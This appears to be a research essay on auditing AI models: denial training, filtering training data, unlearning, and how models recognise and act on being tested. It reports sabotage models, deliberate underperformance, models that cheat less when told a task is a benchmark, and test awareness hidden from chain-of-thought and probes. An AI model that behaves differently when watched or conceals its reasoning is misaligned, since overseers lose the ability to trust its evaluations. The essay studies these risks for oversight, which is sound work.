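Audits also go better when a model hasn't been trained to hide anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing AI caught all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal the sabotage, and didn't flag either of the two harmless models. On AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51% for document models with SFT and 22% for transcript models with KTO. Part of that difference comes from how the models learned their habits. But on the models with KTO, the investigator did slightly worse even with tools that read or alter activations than with ordinary chat, although the researchers had trained the models only to change what they said.

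How much an overseer loses depends on how informative the self-reports were before. Blandfort and Pawar found them biased and not very informative. Models predicted less harmful behaviour from themselves than from AI agents in general, by 15 percentage points on average. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) argues the opposite, that models have real access to their own states, so it is urgent to find out whether training distorts their reports. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Blandfort and Pawar asked about fairly subtle differences between situations, whereas Vaugrante and colleagues studied a large change in a model's whole character, which is the kind of change an overseer most needs to hear about.

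Denial training might also make a model's later self-reports harder to improve. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues found that models trained to explain themselves can end up describing their current behaviour more faithfully than they describe the behaviour in their training targets. This happened only when the training explanations stayed close enough to the models' actual behaviour. Denial training uses descriptions that contradict what the model does. If the result extends to this case, which they did not test, denial training could weaken the link between a model's behaviour and its account of it.

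Bozoukov and colleagues regard self-awareness as a risk, because a model that is aware of its abilities can more easily underperform on a test and hide them. An overseer might accept fewer self-reports in exchange for a model that can't plan around its own strengths. But this argument supports real unawareness, which denial training doesn't provide. With the adapter, 50 of the 56 AuditBench models could still describe the habit they had learned to deny. Such a model might use that information in a plan without mentioning it.

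Sheshadri and colleagues had a better reason for training models to deny their habits. They wanted to give auditors something realistic to practise on. They published the habits, so researchers who use the models aren't misled. The developer of a commercial product would know about the constraint and could attach an adapter to check the model's reports. But a customer who suspected a hidden limit like the one on Claude Fable 5 could only ask the model, and would get a false answer.

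## Keeping facts from a model: filtered training data and disguised tests

The AuditBench models still contained information about their habits after being trained to deny them, so keeping a fact from reaching a model may work better. Developers have tried this by filtering a subject out of the training text and by disguising tests as ordinary work.

### Leaving a subject out of the training text

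In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted to protect models whose weights anyone can download. Anyone can also retrain such a model, and earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps of retraining. They therefore removed text about a hazardous area of science from the training data before training.

The filter has two stages. The first uses a list of technical terms that a language model compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Training documents with fewer than two of these terms pass, and about 92% did. A small classifier then reads the rest and removes those that are probably about the subject. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

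The keyword list is crude by itself. It flagged 9.4% of the documents in the last phase of training, and the classifier cleared almost half of those. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, but they still found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

Researchers filtered text about one subject out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They then tried to teach the models that subject by retraining them on text about it. The filtered models resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

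This is strong evidence that a small amount of retraining can't reverse the model's ignorance, but the ignorance may not be permanent. The retraining used only about 0.05% as much text as the original training, so someone with more text and computing power might still teach the model the subject. The filtering also had only a moderate amount of knowledge to remove, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half the questions on a four-option test.

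### Removing knowledge afterwards

One of the safeguards O'Brien and colleagues used for comparison, *circuit breaking*, resembles unlearning in that it acts on a model that already has the knowledge. It trains adapters to change the model's activations on the forbidden subject from h to a new vector h′ at right angles to the old one, so that

h · h′ = 0

while leaving the activations on other subjects alone. The aim is to scramble the model's processing of the forbidden subject.

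The knowledge often survives such training. O'Brien and colleagues quote an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over an ability, which a little further training can remove. Kane and colleagues' test for hidden habits relies on the same kind of quick relearning. By that standard, a model trained to forget a subject usually still has a trace of it, while a model trained on filtered data has little or none.

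Quick relearning may also reveal a trace of the facts that other tests miss. Dingeto tested for hidden answers in a model after unlearning and found none, but he used different models and unlearning methods from the retraining studies, so the results don't directly conflict.

Filtering does not stop a model from using facts that someone gives it, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they put the missing information into filtered models' prompts. Circuit breaking helped with this weakness, so the two methods complement each other. But no defence they tested held when they combined retraining with supplied documents.

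### Filtering single words

Removing whole documents discards harmless text and can still miss a stray sentence. In 2019, researchers found that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, had learned some French from short quotations in them. Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology.

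In one version, the model reads the medical words but doesn't learn to predict them. The training minimises

loss = −Σ mₜ log p(token t | earlier tokens)

where mₜ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. In the sentence "The nurse gave him insulin before lunch", the model might learn nothing from predicting "insulin", but it could still use the word to predict "lunch". It may therefore form some idea of what insulin is. In the second version, the researchers also replace each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the word.

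The placeholder version had the largest effect. The biggest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents slowed learning only about 30-fold. On two medical exams, models with filtered tokens scored about as well as guessing, and their scores on other subjects did not noticeably drop. They also resisted retraining ten times better than a model treated with a leading unlearning method.

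Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models, across sizes from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that with computing power C, an unfiltered model's loss on medical text is C^(−0.10) and a filtered model's is C^(−0.05):

| Computing power C | Loss with filtering | Computing power for the same loss without filtering | Slowdown |
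|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.79 | 10 | 10 times |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 100 | 100 times |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 1,000 | 1,000 times |

The slowdown grows with model size because filtered models improve more slowly than unfiltered ones, but their loss still falls. A larger filtered model therefore has more medical knowledge than a smaller one, even though it is further behind an unfiltered model of its own size.

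Rathi and Radford also trained the filtered models to refuse medical questions. The models with filtered tokens learned to refuse more reliably than the unfiltered one, although earlier work suggested the training might fail because a model may need to know something about a subject to recognise it. So a model can know very little medicine and still recognise a medical question, which means it could also learn which subject it is bad at. The placeholders might help it do so, because they mark the gaps in its training text, but Rathi and Radford did not test this.

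### Why a constraint is harder to leave out

A model can work for years without coming across a particular medical fact, but a constraint on the model itself affects its work. Even if Anthropic had removed every mention of hidden limits from Fable's training text, Fable's weak answers or a user's remark could still have revealed the limit, much as J learned of her face blindness from one talk show.

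Developers could also filter out text about how AI systems are trained and tested. In a 2026 study, Katharina Deckenbach and colleagues found that models with knowledge of how tests are designed may score as safer, even when they don't mention being tested, so filtering might make test results more realistic. But it would also remove much of what a model needs to help with AI research, and the model could still find the information with a search tool.

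Training a model on text about AI can change its behaviour in unexpected ways. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) wrote roughly 164,000 documents describing a fictional family of models that add the sign "§" to an answer whenever they believe they are taking a test. After training on these documents, Qwen3.5-27B began to do the same, most reliably when the prompt identified it as a member of the family. A training data filter would have to catch stories and product descriptions as well as technical papers.

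### How well models recognise tests

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested *evaluation awareness*. In an early example from 2024, Claude 3 Opus noticed an out-of-place sentence in a test and suggested that someone had inserted it "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that by October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was telling its testers that it thought they were testing it.

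A model may behave differently in a test than in real use. According to the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted in Willison (2025), Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of safety tests. The model had often said that the scenarios were tests, so Anthropic did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real emergency.

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement. They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, updated the method with 746 transcripts and 12 models. They put up to five questions to each model about each transcript, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to measure performance. The score is the share of answers that point to a test:

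P(test) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K) / K

where K is the number of questions and each v is 1 for "test" and 0 for "real use". A transcript that gets four answers of "test" out of five scores 0.8.

Both groups report the *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best model in Needham's study reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 on tasks where an AI works with tools. In the newer study, the models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models.

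Some of this recognition depends on style. Li and colleagues found that every model they compared was less likely to mistake real conversations for tests when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the AI's side. The writer's identity explained 11% of the variation in scores, though it is not evidence of whether a conversation is a test. The models were also answering a direct question about a transcript, which is easier than becoming suspicious during a task.

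### Whether larger models recognise tests better

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) looked for the same information in activations. It trained probes on 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and found that the signal grew steadily with model size. The researchers left out the Qwen models, which did not fit the trend, because they suspected that those models' training data included test questions.

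Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included Qwen and compared more sizes within it. He also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | AUROC of the best probe | Accuracy of the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.79 | 47.5% |
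| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.69 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.73 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.76 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.66 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.59 | 50.7% |

As the models get larger, the signal rises and falls in Qwen and declines in Gemma. Manek found no sign that the models had memorised the questions, so there was little reason to exclude Qwen. The results don't completely contradict the earlier study, which used a newer generation of Gemma and a much larger Llama. But they make it unlikely that the signal grows with model size as a general rule, at least for models like these.

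Both studies report the best probe from any layer, which is a weakness because larger models usually have more layers and so more chances to produce a high score by luck. The probes may also be detecting vocabulary. In Qwen 32B, the signal was strongest after about two of 64 layers, when the model has done little more than combine nearby words. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the whole context earlier, but he can't rule out simpler explanations.

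In most of Manek's models, the activations contained a clearer signal than the answers. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen had the best probe in its family, but its answers were no better than guessing. These small models resemble the compressed ones in this respect.

The evidence for growth in test awareness is better among the most capable models, where developers have changed the training as well as the size. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the share of cases where Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training, while the model's size stayed the same.

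Training a model for another purpose can also make it better at recognising tests. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models fine-tuned to flatter users and agree with them also seemed to get better at detecting signs of a test. Steering GPT-OSS-20b towards this kind of flattery had a similar effect. A plausible reason is that pleasing someone requires working out what they want, and a tester wants something different from an ordinary user. Developers who train a model to understand its users may therefore also teach it to recognise testers.

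### Recognition that a model does not mention

Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by searching a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its answer, for remarks about tests. This can miss most of the recognition. Donnelly and colleagues cite figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Claude Opus:

| | Mentioned a test without prompting | Identified the test when asked afterwards |
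|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 45.5% |

Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that Opus 4.6, the newer model, was less aware. The question itself may have made Opus 4.6 think of tests, but Opus 4.5 got the same hint and did much worse.

The trend in how often models say they recognize a test also differs between models. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models. OpenAI warns that reasoning about tests and oversight may not stay readable in the chain of thought as training continues.

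Anthropic also has an investigator with tools for reading a model's activations examine each test transcript, and another model judges whether recognition of the test influenced a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card gives almost no estimate of how much the recognition changed Mythos's behaviour, or in which direction.

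It is hard to know how far to trust such tools, because nobody can check whether a model recognised a particular test. Donnelly and colleagues tried to solve this by training their "§" model further, so that it would stop writing about tests in its reasoning but still add the § to its answers. On one set of exam questions, the original Qwen mentioned in 34.5% of cases that it might be answering a test question. The trained model did so in 17% of cases, but added the § to 99.7% of its answers.

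They then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations with three methods: ten linear probes, a tool similar to the logit lens, and a language model trained to answer questions about activations. At the best position in the text, the best version of each method had a median AUROC between 0.63 and 0.72. All three were close to chance on at least one of the four sets of prompts.

This result suggests that a model can be aware of being tested even when a probe finds nothing, but it may exaggerate the weakness of the tools. The model added the sign mainly when a prompt looked like an exam question and rarely when a request only seemed intended to test its safety, so the tools may have been detecting a broader kind of suspicion than the sign represents. The researchers had also trained the model to keep adding the sign while it stopped writing about tests. The result is evidence that the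 two can separate, but the change from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is better evidence that this happens without anyone intending it.

### Attempts to reduce recognition

Steering can suppress some of the recognition. Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to write code in one style during tests and another in real use, then steered its activations towards real use. The test style became less common. Donnelly and colleagues used a vector from that work on their own model and compared it with a sentence in the prompt stating that the exchange was not a test:

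| Prompts | "§" without intervention | Steered towards real use | Told it is not a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 90.6% | 0.1% |
| Questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 99.9% | 79.1% | 0.5% |
| Reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 63.2% | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| Real conversations (WildChat) | 14.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Steering almost eliminated the sign where it was already uncommon, but had much less effect on obvious tests. A stronger vector might have worked better, but the researchers were already using the strongest settings that did not damage the model's performance. A model might also detect the steering, as some of Lindsey's did, which would give it another reason to suspect a test.

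The false sentence worked far better, but it is doubtful that the model believed it. When the prompt stated that the model was in real use, the sign still appeared on 98.3% of the exam questions. The two statements don't mean the same thing, because a developer may test a model that is already in use. The model may also have been following its rule literally, leaving out the sign because the prompt had ruled out a test.

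Developers can also make the test more realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from 54,218 real coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the last turn and had GPT-6 Astra continue from there, while another model imitated the responses of the software tools. When a third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared the simulated work with the original, it mistook the simulation for the original 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

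Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. The disguise therefore worked less well on the more capable model, although some of the difference may reflect how readily each model mentions a test. The older GPT-5.6 Sol also judged the simulation's realism, and Astra may see differences that Sol misses. In the original work, the rate was 0.76%, but OpenAI considers that comparison less informative because several other models produced the original work.

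OpenAI then excluded every task where either model had mentioned a test. On the remaining tasks, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious violations than Sol, close to the 53% on all tasks. The tasks where a model mentioned a test therefore do not explain the improvement. Astra could still have behaved better because it recognized tests without mentioning them, since OpenAI also found that Astra puts less incriminating information in its reasoning than Sol does.

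Recognizing a test doesn't always change what a model does. Amelie Knecht and colleagues added or removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of open models and found small effects at most. Newer models may be different. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat. Adding a sentence that identified the task as part of a benchmark reduced cheating from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1, but from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2. The result is tentative because the experiment used a single task and took only a few days. If it holds up, Fable 5.2 could look much more honest in tests than it is in ordinary use.

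In the long term, Anthropic instead wants Claude to behave the same "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". A model that did this could recognise every test without making the results misleading, much as the indifferent robot could know about its off switch and leave it alone. peralice's experiment suggests that Fable 5.2 does not yet behave this way. Until models do, *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) recommends that developers keep using tests but claim less from the results.

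### Which attempt has lasted better

Filtering training data has held up better than disguising tests as models have grown. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size, while the newest models from several companies recognise more tests than their predecessors did. This is probably because filtering removes the material a model would learn from, so greater ability gives it little extra to work with. But a model has to read a test to take it, and a more capable model detects more of the details that make the test look artificial.

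Researchers have tested data filtering and disguised tests on very different systems. The largest filtered model had 6.9 billion parameters and no tools of its own, while the evidence about disguise comes partly from the most capable models in use. More capable models may learn more from the few passages that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford found that a stricter filter could make up for an inaccurate classifier if the model had enough training, but a stricter filter also removes more harmless text.

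Filtering has also succeeded at an easier task than hiding tests from a model. A model that lacks a medical fact will go on lacking it until someone supplies it or, if the model has a search tool, until it realises it needs the fact and looks it up. If developers filtered out all knowledge of AI testing, a model might not know the word "benchmark", but it would still see evidence of testing in the thousands of exam questions it received from people who never used the answers.
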